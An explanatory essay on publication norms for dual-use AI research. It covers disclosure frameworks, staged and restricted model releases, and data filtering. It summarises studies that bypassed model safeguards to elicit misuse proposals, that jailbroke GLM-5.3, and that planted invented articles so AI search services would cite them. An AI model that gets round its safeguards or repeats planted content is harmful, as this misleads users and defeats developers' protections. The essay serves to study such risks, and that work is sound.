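Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after an argument about GPT-2, a text-writing model whose full version OpenAI initially withheld in February 2019. OpenAI described this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for warning the maker of faulty software before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. The team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to help others learn to detect it argued that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane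 and Dafoe wanted to know whether arguments that work for software flaws also work for AI research.

Their test covers only deliberate misuse. Publication has other effects, such as advancing science and letting outsiders see what laboratories are working on, so a result that fails the test may still be worth publishing.

### The assessment step by step

The framework comes down to five questions:

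1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway?
2. Could they use it?
3. Would publication help defenders look for a fix?
4. Does a good fix exist?
5. How quickly and cheaply would the fix reach everyone who needs it?

Publishing a result gives attackers little if they would probably discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. Likewise, defenders gain nothing from a warning about a danger they already know.

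Researchers often argue for publishing a result because another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every group could use the same argument, and all of them would publish. But a researcher who holds back while rivals publish loses the credit without preventing any misuse. The rule makes most sense in a field with few enough groups to reach an agreement.

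A publication helps attackers only if they can use it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. The people who gain most therefore have enough skill to apply the result but not enough to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher publishes. A new idea mainly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, whereas working code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

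Researchers also have to consider whether knowledge meant for defence would be useful for attack, or the reverse. A forger can use a program that detects machine-written text to learn what to avoid. Nuclear engineering favours attackers much more heavily, since the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

A publication may give defenders an idea for a fix or may just warn them of a problem. A warning is most valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one to look at. The number of additional people who will start working on the problem once they hear about it also matters.

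Sometimes a fix exists but is hard to apply everywhere. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand, building by building, and give up master keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw is normal. Shevlane and Dafoe think the two trades developed different habits because some flaws are easier to fix than others.

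They advise researchers to apply these questions to a line of research as well as to a single paper. Some people thought GPT-2 was harmless because its users could not easily control what it wrote about, but later models had already begun to remove that limitation. Considering the whole line of research makes the assessment more realistic but also more speculative, because the researcher has to guess what other people will build.

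### Why publishing usually helps in software security

Software flaws are well suited to publication. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install updates automatically. Finding a flaw is also normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers have a good chance of finding it themselves, and keeping it secret gains little time.

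Publicity also presses software vendors to patch flaws. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. This is good evidence that publicity makes vendors act, but weaker evidence that it reduces harm, because customers still have to install the patch and attackers read the announcements too. Arora, Telang and Xu, in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treated the timing of disclosure as the choice of a planner who decides how long a vendor may work on a patch before the flaw becomes public.

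The timing has changed a great deal since then. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's analysts found that in 2018 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after a patch was available. In 2024 they began an average of one day before the patch, and in 2025 an estimated seven days before. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes exploitation before a patch is available as routine. A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months can lower the average a lot, so it doesn't describe the typical flaw. Meanwhile, defenders have become slower. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026), citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that the median time to patch has risen from 32 days.

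AI may push both trends further. Melissa Hathaway argues, in an article abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), that AI models now find exploitable flaws at unprecedented speed and that governments and companies urgently need to repair them faster. A security researcher quoted in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* thinks anyone who finds a flaw should now assume somebody else has found it too, and should give vendors less than the customary 90 days of private warning.

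These changes affect the decision in opposite ways. If attackers find flaws sooner on their own, secrecy is worth less. But if organisations take longer to install patches, publication leaves them exposed for longer. Publishing may still be the better choice for most software flaws, though its advantage is less certain than it was in 2006.

### Why the argument may not carry over to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social behaviour, which is much harder to patch than software. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no company can replace with an update. Warning the public about fake text also has a drawback, because people who learn to distrust what they read may stop believing true reports as well.

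Software that detects AI-made material would help, but attackers can adapt to it. When Grover's developers removed the fake articles that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector first trained on many of them. A detector can also be impractical even if it works in principle. To catch fake voices, a telephone company might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

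Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that attackers would usually get AI knowledge without publication. A government's propaganda agency might have staff who could repeat the research, but many other attackers would not, so considering only the most capable attacker is misleading. The defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers. Those researchers may be the most likely to make the discovery without help, in which case publication adds little to the defence.

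They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They base this on examples and comparisons between fields, without measurements of harm. The argument is strongest for AI that imitates people. The case for openness may still partly hold for AI that finds holes in software, because patches can fix those holes.

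Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, expect AI hacking agents to favour attackers in the short term, because attacking already takes fewer resources than defending and the agents reduce the skill it requires. In the long run, they think, the same technology may give more people access to good defences. The outlook in biology looks worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which suggests that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that research meant for defence can speed up attacks.

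### Comparing months of exposure

A small calculation shows how the five answers combine. Let $A$ be the month in which attackers can first use a flaw and $D$ the month in which defences are complete, both counted from the day the researcher finds it. The number of months in which people are exposed is then

$$E = \max(0,\; D - A).$$

All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Researcher's choice | Attackers have the flaw ($A$) | Defences complete ($D$) | Months exposed ($E$) |
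|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fix | Publish | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Slow fix | Warn defenders privately | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Quick fix | Publish | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Quick fix | Say nothing | 8 | 12 | 4 |

In the slow case, publication speeds up the defenders by three months, because more people work on the problem, but speeds up the attackers by seven, so a private warning is better. In the quick case, publication speeds up the defenders by ten months and the attackers by seven, so publication is better than silence.

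Several inputs can reverse these answers:

- **How soon attackers would find the flaw unaided.** With a slow fix, a private warning is better only if they would need more than four months. If they would find it in month 3, the warning leaves people exposed for nine months, and publishing, at eight, becomes slightly better.
- **How fast the fix spreads after publication.** Publishing beats the four months of exposure in the alternatives only if defences are complete before month 5.
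- **How well a private warning works.** If the warned defenders in the slow case finished by month 8, nobody would be exposed at all. But if they put the work off until after month 16, publishing would have been better.
- **How much harm each month does.** Publication may bring in many new attackers. In the quick case, silence becomes the better choice if a month of exposure after publication does more than four times as much harm as a month of exposure under silence.

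If no fix exists, $D$ never arrives and the researcher can only delay the harm. Over two years, people would be exposed for 23 months if the researcher published the result and for 16 months if the researcher kept it secret.

The quick case also compares publication with a poor alternative. A vendor who could fix the flaw within a month of its publication could probably fix it just as quickly after a private warning, long before attackers arrived in month 8. Publishing after the fix would then do little harm to anyone who had installed the patch, which is the reason for warning the vendor first.

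The table assumes that defenders need a fix and have no use for the result itself, but they may want to run an AI model that finds software flaws. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) works out what happens when withholding a model delays both attackers and defenders. A rich attacker may be able to steal the model, copy its abilities by studying its answers, or use a similar one from abroad, options that the volunteers who maintain free software often don't have.

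In Commey's model, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute. If the group's chance of finding one is constant over time, at rate $\lambda$ per year, its average wait is $1/\lambda$ years and its chance of still lacking a substitute after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Releasing a model of usefulness $q$ therefore adds, on average,

$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

to what the group can do at that date. Commey's baseline gives sophisticated attackers a rate of 0.95, or an average wait of about 1.05 years, and defenders a rate of 0.70, or about 1.43 years. After one year, release would add about 39% of $q$ to the attackers' abilities and about 50% to the defenders'. On these assumptions, withholding the model holds back defenders more than the attackers it is supposed to stop.

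That doesn't account for opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would never look for a substitute. Their rate is close to zero, so release gives them nearly all of $q$. The decision then depends on how much harm they would do, how much good the defenders would do, and how bad it would be if nobody could take the model back.

Commey applies the same approach to giving defenders a head start. It works only if they put their protection in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate $\mu$, attackers find substitutes at rate $\lambda_S$ and the head start lasts $\tau$ years, the probability of success is

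$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

Suppose defenders take six months on average (another invented figure), so that $\mu = 2$. With Commey's baseline rate for attackers, a six-month head start succeeds about 52% of the time and a one-year head start about 64%. Even an endless head start would succeed only 68% of the time, because some attackers would still beat the defenders. Beyond a certain point, helping defenders work faster is more useful than giving them more time.

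Commey counts releases by competitors among the ways attackers can get a substitute, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude them from consideration. Commey predicts what one release would change, while Shevlane and Dafoe look for a rule that a whole field could follow. A researcher can reasonably use both approaches, and should be suspicious if only the more convenient one favours publication.

Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and each came out best for some combination of inputs, so the model can't be used to choose one policy for every case. How often each policy came out best depended strongly on the range of values Commey allowed. The practical lesson is to estimate the waiting times separately for strong attackers, opportunists and defenders, since a single figure for "how long until everyone has it" hides the differences that determine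 which policy is best.

### A toxicity filter turned around

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published a test of how easily someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. Urbina's company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, uses software that proposes new molecules and scores them as possible medicines. The scoring normally penalises predicted toxicity, but the researchers changed it to reward toxicity for a talk at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons.

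The software produced 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The molecules included known chemical weapons and many new substances that the software predicted would be more toxic. The researchers were uneasy about having gone even that far. They did not narrow the list, and they made and tested none of the molecules.

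The study therefore showed that it takes very little effort to turn a safety filter into a search tool. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, points out that the study did not show that any of the new molecules is toxic. Nor did the study show that anyone could manufacture one or turn it into a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar quoted by Scientific American, said that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice, and she thought that regulation based on the study could be premature. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins University, replied in effect that generating candidates quickly could still speed up the work of someone who had the other skills.

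von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, criticised the study more sharply. Practically everyone in computational drug design already knew that one could reverse such a filter, and a prediction of toxicity is a long way from a usable weapon. In terms of Shevlane and Dafoe's questions, capable attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, and less capable ones couldn't have used it. If so, the Goldilocks zone was nearly empty and publication did little harm.

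A warning like this may be valuable even when it contains no new technical information, because people can know how a tool works and still fail to see what somebody else might do with it. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, the company's chief executive, reproduces the researchers' admission that the idea of misuse "had never previously struck us", despite their decades in the field.

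The researchers left out details of their method, and according to the slides, the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. Ekins lists what followed: contact with the White House, a phone call from the FBI, and invitations from bodies that work on chemical weapons. These responses show that the work drew attention, which may lead to better defences, but they don't show that an attack became harder. Once the researchers had generated the 40,000 molecules, they could choose only what to tell people about them. Ekins ends by asking whether the work should have been published at all, and recommends weighing benefits and risks before such work begins.

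### Whether researchers who see the danger do anything about it

AI systems that break into computers are a good example because their harmful use is obvious. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present such systems. In each system, a language model chooses and carries out the steps of an attack on a real or simulated target, as a company might do to test its own security.

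Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through a database search and 19 more by following citations of two early papers. They assessed each paper on eleven points, such as whether it identifies who might be harmed and whether it advises defenders. The points come from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe scored the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the same papers as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

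They found that 31 papers (57%) acknowledged the possibility of misuse, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. A countermeasure counted as concrete if the paper reported a flaw to those who could fix it, restricted access to the system for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Far more papers (91%) described precautions that protected the experiment, such as running the system on an isolated network. Those precautions don't prevent misuse once somebody else has the code, and half of the papers released their code or included the prompts for the attacks.

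The gap depends partly on what counts as a countermeasure. If general advice such as keeping systems up to date counts, about a third of the papers offered one. This may be the fairer figure, because only one paper reported a new flaw in ordinary software. The rest seem mostly to have automated known attacks, against which known defences should help. Happe and Cito also tried the very charitable assumption that code was withheld for safety whenever a paper didn't mention it. On that assumption, 70% of the papers had some countermeasure, though 96% then counted as showing awareness of the danger.

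Of the 31 papers that acknowledged misuse, only seven (23%) reported something concrete, compared with 4% of the papers that did not mention misuse. With so few papers, the difference could be due to chance. So the audit gives little reason to think that asking researchers to discuss misuse will by itself make them act on it.

The audit covers only what these papers report. Some researchers may have warned a vendor privately without saying so in the paper, and Happe and Cito call a missing item a reporting gap, without accusing anyone. The audit also does not measure whether publication helped attackers or whether the eight countermeasures worked. A paper with no countermeasure could still favour defence if companies used its system to find and repair their own weaknesses. But the audit does show that most of these papers gave readers little information to answer the questions about fixes.

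### Whether a language model can find the harmful use

An attacker who can't understand a research paper may be able to ask a language model for help. Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this possibility in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*. They chose 51 recent papers on language processing that seemed open to misuse, including work on reducing bias. They then bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5-pro and had each model write a proposal for using each paper's data or methods to cause harm, which produced 153 proposals. Each model then scored all the proposals from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness.

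In all five research areas, all three models produced proposals that Hashemi and colleagues considered technically plausible and harmful. This suggests that the good intentions behind a paper offer little protection, and that an attacker may no longer need to think of the harmful use unaided. Such help could extend what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone to people with less skill. Happe and colleagues similarly argue that AI agents have sharply reduced the skill an attacker needs for hacking.

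But a plausible proposal may not work as an attack, and nobody carried any of these out. The models only simulated the results, and no human expert rated them. Because Hashemi and colleagues picked papers that looked open to misuse, the study can't show what share of ordinary research is at risk. It also didn't test how much worse a model's plan would have been without the paper, which is the comparison that matters most when deciding whether to publish. If a model could have written an equally good plan from general knowledge, the paper didn't help it. Nobody asked the models to write defensive proposals from the same papers either, so the study can't show which side would gain more.

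The scores also depend on which model does the judging. GPT-4.1 gave the three sets of proposals average overall scores of 4.39 to 4.48, compared with 3.96 to 4.09 from Grok-3 and 3.54 to 3.79 from Gemini-2.5-pro. The models agreed most closely on harmfulness and differed more on whether the plans would work. In one case GPT-4.1 recorded that a proposal named its dataset, but the other two models noticed that it didn't. If a laboratory screened its papers by sending every proposal that scored 4 or more to a human reviewer, the reviewer would see nearly all of these proposals with GPT-4.1 as the judge and fewer than half with Gemini-2.5-pro.

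## How much to release: open, staged, restricted or withheld

After judging whether a result favours attackers, a researcher can release all of it, some parts of it or none of it. An AI result usually has several parts, such as an idea, measurements, code, training data and a trained model. The table lists the main choices, starting with the most open.

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs science and defenders | Whether the researcher can undo it |
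|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Nothing directly; it relies on defenders making better use of the result than attackers | Nothing, since anyone can check it and build on it | No |
| Publish the paper without the tools | Keeps a ready-made tool from people who couldn't build one | Others must rebuild the work before they can check it | The tools can follow later, but the idea is out |
| Staged release: weaker versions first | Gives time to look for misuse before the strongest version is public | Outsiders wait months to test the strongest version | Only the stages still to come |
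| Restricted access | Keeps out unvetted people, and lets the holder watch the rest | Defenders and critics who are not on the list go without | Yes, unless somebody leaks or copies it |
| Private warning to defenders | Gives the people who can fix the problem a head start | Other researchers learn nothing yet, and unwarned defenders stay exposed | The researcher can publish later but can't take back the warning |
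| Silence | Keeps the result from everyone until somebody else finds it | Nobody prepares | Yes, by publishing |

Releasing a model and waiting to release it can both do permanent harm. The last column seems to favour caution because researchers can still publish a model they have kept private, but can't take back weights they have posted. However, if attackers find a flaw during six months of silence, defenders have lost six months in which they could have worked on it.

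Some of the options between open release and withholding are also less secure than they look. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Distributing a program without its source code protects less than it used to, because language models can turn the program back into readable code, as Happe and colleagues point out. They would withhold a hacking tool entirely if it made misuse much easier without helping defence nearly as much, although they recognise that this goes against the hacker tradition of full disclosure.

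### GPT-2 and the first staged release

GPT-2 is the best-documented staged release. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, announced the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released a paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them for misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing.

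OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work. It expected that only a few organisations could do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss what to publish. In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, it set out the plan for a staged release.

OpenAI released the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, in February. It followed with models of 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model of 1.5 billion in November. It also gave four outside research groups early access to the larger models, under a legal agreement or through a secure connection.

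Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, described what OpenAI watched for in those nine months. They divided possible attackers into people with little skill, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those backed by states. To look for the first two kinds, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns.

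OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that they were writing code to do it, and most seemed to understand little about machine learning. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted it, so OpenAI's warning about misuse may have attracted some would-be abusers. They could not observe well-funded groups in the same way, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

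The outside groups produced more direct evidence:

- Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was. The 355-million model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last step added so little that OpenAI became more willing to take it.
- A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and showed that they could produce propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism.

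OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August the company had estimated that everyday use would require 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 95%, a detector can wrongly flag more articles than it correctly catches. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written, a detector that was 95% accurate on both kinds would catch 95 of them but also wrongly flag 495 human-written articles, about five for every machine-written one it caught. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag about ten.

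By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. A student in Munich planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University did publish one, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI continued its staged release even after larger models were public, because it wanted the field to have a complete test case.

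Many people suspected that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) recorded the theory that OpenAI did so because newspapers give more coverage to research that sounds dangerous. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, left open whether withholding the model was right, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, mainly because its author thought that side had received little careful attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it, arguing that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

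The complaint about checking is easier to assess than OpenAI's motives, which outsiders can't determine. In May OpenAI published hundreds of thousands of samples from all four models, which let anyone study the text's biases and how to detect it. But samples don't show what happens when someone retrains the model for a bad purpose, and until November only OpenAI and its partners could test that on the full version.

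In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay may have prevented misuse, but GPT-2 may also never have been very dangerous, or the misuse may have happened where OpenAI couldn't see it. These explanations are hard to tell apart without a comparable model that was released all at once. Staged release is also inherently weak as a test, because each stage shows how people use the weaker model when the question is what they would do with the stronger one.

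### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Seven years later, Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to secure their software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this as differential access, limited to a few major technology companies. Participants included Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon's cloud business, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

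Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explained in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic wanted to give trusted defenders a head start because it expected other models to gain the same abilities before long. The defenders used that head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, whereas early users of GPT-2 had very little to repair.

The old suspicion came back too. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who found it convenient that Anthropic announced a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did test it, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records a significant improvement over earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks.

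*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, then reviewed all the public evidence the group could find. It separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to break in. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had called its equal, was about three months ahead. Epoch AI thought the sceptics had been misled partly by results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly by tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

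The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked free software, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves defenders' time.

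So publicity was only part of the danger. But the 10,000 vulnerabilities are poor evidence that defenders needed this particular model, because some of the benefit may have come from the money and attention, which Anthropic could have provided along with an older model.

The restriction on this class of model lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic went from choosing who could use the model to choosing which requests it would answer. This hinders defenders less, since a volunteer who maintains free software no longer has to be on a list of approved users, but it works only if the safeguards recognise dangerous requests. The developer also has to keep the weights private, because anyone who has them can remove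 the safeguards.

### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer who plans to release a model's weights openly can't filter users' requests after release, but can try to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge. Before training, the developer runs a filter over the training text and discards the documents it marks as dangerous. The developer hopes that users will find it harder to teach the model the missing knowledge than to train away its refusals.

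For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing material related to biological weapons from the training text of some of them. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when they were given it, for example through a search tool.

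The Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to hacking in a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It opened the model to paying customers on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, as Willison noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor scored 33%.

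The filter therefore doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still gained 48 points on its predecessor, instead of the 57.5 it would have gained without the filter, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the increase. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the released model with Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks. The two did about equally well, and neither completed the hardest network.

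Filtering probably works better for biological weapons than for hacking, because knowledge of particular pathogens appears in a fairly small set of documents and a model can be useful without them. Hacking relies on the same understanding of programs that customers pay for, so a model can work out much of what the filter removed. Deep Ignorance also used small models, which may be less able than larger ones to fill gaps by reasoning.

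### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model protects people only until somebody else releases a similar one. The measured lag between the best closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long that takes.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated each major open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. Earlier releases ranged from 71 days behind for Llama 3.1 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. By 3 December Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag at release is more useful here because that is when an attacker can first download the model.

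The lag is longer in hacking. In October 2026, Barry calculated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

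So withholding a leading model might gain two to seven months before a similar model is released, and Mythos Preview fits that range. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after Anthropic's announcement, and Fasano and colleagues judged its hacking ability to be similar. They got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in that comparison. The gap was just under seven months if measured instead to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI matched with the slightly stronger Mythos 5.

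Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made it pointless to debate restricting Mythos. That is true if the aim is to keep Mythos's abilities from attackers permanently. A delay of a few months is still useful if defenders can finish most of their repairs in that time. It would be long enough to patch a browser, but far too short to replace the locks in every building that uses a master key.

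The estimate has other weaknesses. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the strongest attackers may not need to wait for a public one. Withholding a model could also lengthen the lag, because competitors couldn't train their own models on its answers.

The lag is an even poorer guide for a researcher deciding about one finding, because it varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months in general ability, six to seven in hacking, and about seven in working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. The lag for a single finding can differ from all of these. To match a whole model, a competitor has to collect data, buy computing time and train for weeks, but a trick that fits in one sentence spreads as soon as somebody reads it. A result that depends on rare data or a special laboratory, however,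 may stay out of reach for years, no matter how good open-weight models become.

Publishing a security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, each costing roughly $1,000 in computing. The months of lag in general ability did not prevent this. A developer who has received a private warning therefore needs to deliver the fix to users as soon as possible after publishing it.

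### A partial release and its three reasons

A study of AI search shows how researchers combine several of these choices. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined ten services, such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, that search the web and answer questions with links to their sources. They asked whether an ordinary person could get invented material into those answers just by posting it on websites that the services often cite.

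They published articles about a made-up concept, and eight of the ten services cited them within a week. They also paid $14 to a company that sells visibility in AI answers. The company put up 13 posts about an invented research topic in 28 minutes, and an hour later the Chinese service Doubao cited one of them and repeated its false details.

Liu and colleagues reported their findings privately to all ten services, and six acknowledged them. They published the measurements but withheld the templates they used to write the articles, along with other tools that would make misuse easier. They gave three reasons for publishing: the threat is already commercial, the measurements will help defenders more than manipulators, and without them nobody could judge how serious the problem is.

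The purchase supports the claim about commerce, because it shows that at least one company sells the service and that it worked once. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one purchase doesn't show the success rate across the market. They also surveyed 13 companies, but relied on the companies' own advertisements. Not all of those companies offer to plant posts across several websites, and the number that do is three in the paper's text but six in its table. Even though a market exists, sellers may still have things to learn. In one comparison, a single article on a website that the services often cited was noticed sooner than 20 on a website they rarely cited. A seller who learned this could use fewer articles.

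The claim that defenders gain more is the hardest of the three to accept. The paper shows which websites each service prefers, and for 22 publishing platforms it records how hard it is to open an account, how many posts a new user can make and how quickly moderators review them. A manipulator could use this to choose where to start. Defenders can use it to decide which sources to watch, but Liu and colleagues say they have not tested any of the defences they suggest and don't know how often those would flag honest posts. Manipulators could collect much of the same information by asking the services questions and opening accounts, so the paper may save them only a few weeks of work, which makes the harm smaller but doesn't show that defenders gain more.

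Withholding the templates doesn't change this balance much. The methods section describes their layout and the features meant to make an article look authoritative, and a reader could ask a language model to write something similar. Withholding them probably stops only people who would have used a finished tool but wouldn't have read the paper.

The argument that people need evidence is stronger for some readers than for others. The ten services had already received the findings, so they didn't need a public paper, although publication may put pressure on the four that hadn't acknowledged the findings. Policymakers, other researchers and people who read AI answers hadn't been warned, and they need to know that the manipulation works, how quickly it works and how long it lasts. When Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, some services kept citing them for the remaining four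 days of the experiment. But none of these readers needs to know which websites accept a new account within minutes. Liu and colleagues could have published the success rates and sent the names of the easiest websites only to the search services and the websites themselves.

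## Who decides what is withheld: researchers, reviewers or the state

Liu and colleagues decided for themselves what to leave out of their study of AI search, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-2. Most AI researchers make this decision themselves. But a result stays private only if every team that has it withholds it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten teams hold the same dangerous result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish. The result stays private only if all ten judge correctly, so the chance that it gets out is

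$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, everyone who could take some action estimates how much good it would do, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors, so whoever acts is likely to be the person with the most optimistic error. Similarly, the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. Adding more people to the model makes a harmful release more likely, even though they are all well-meaning and careful.

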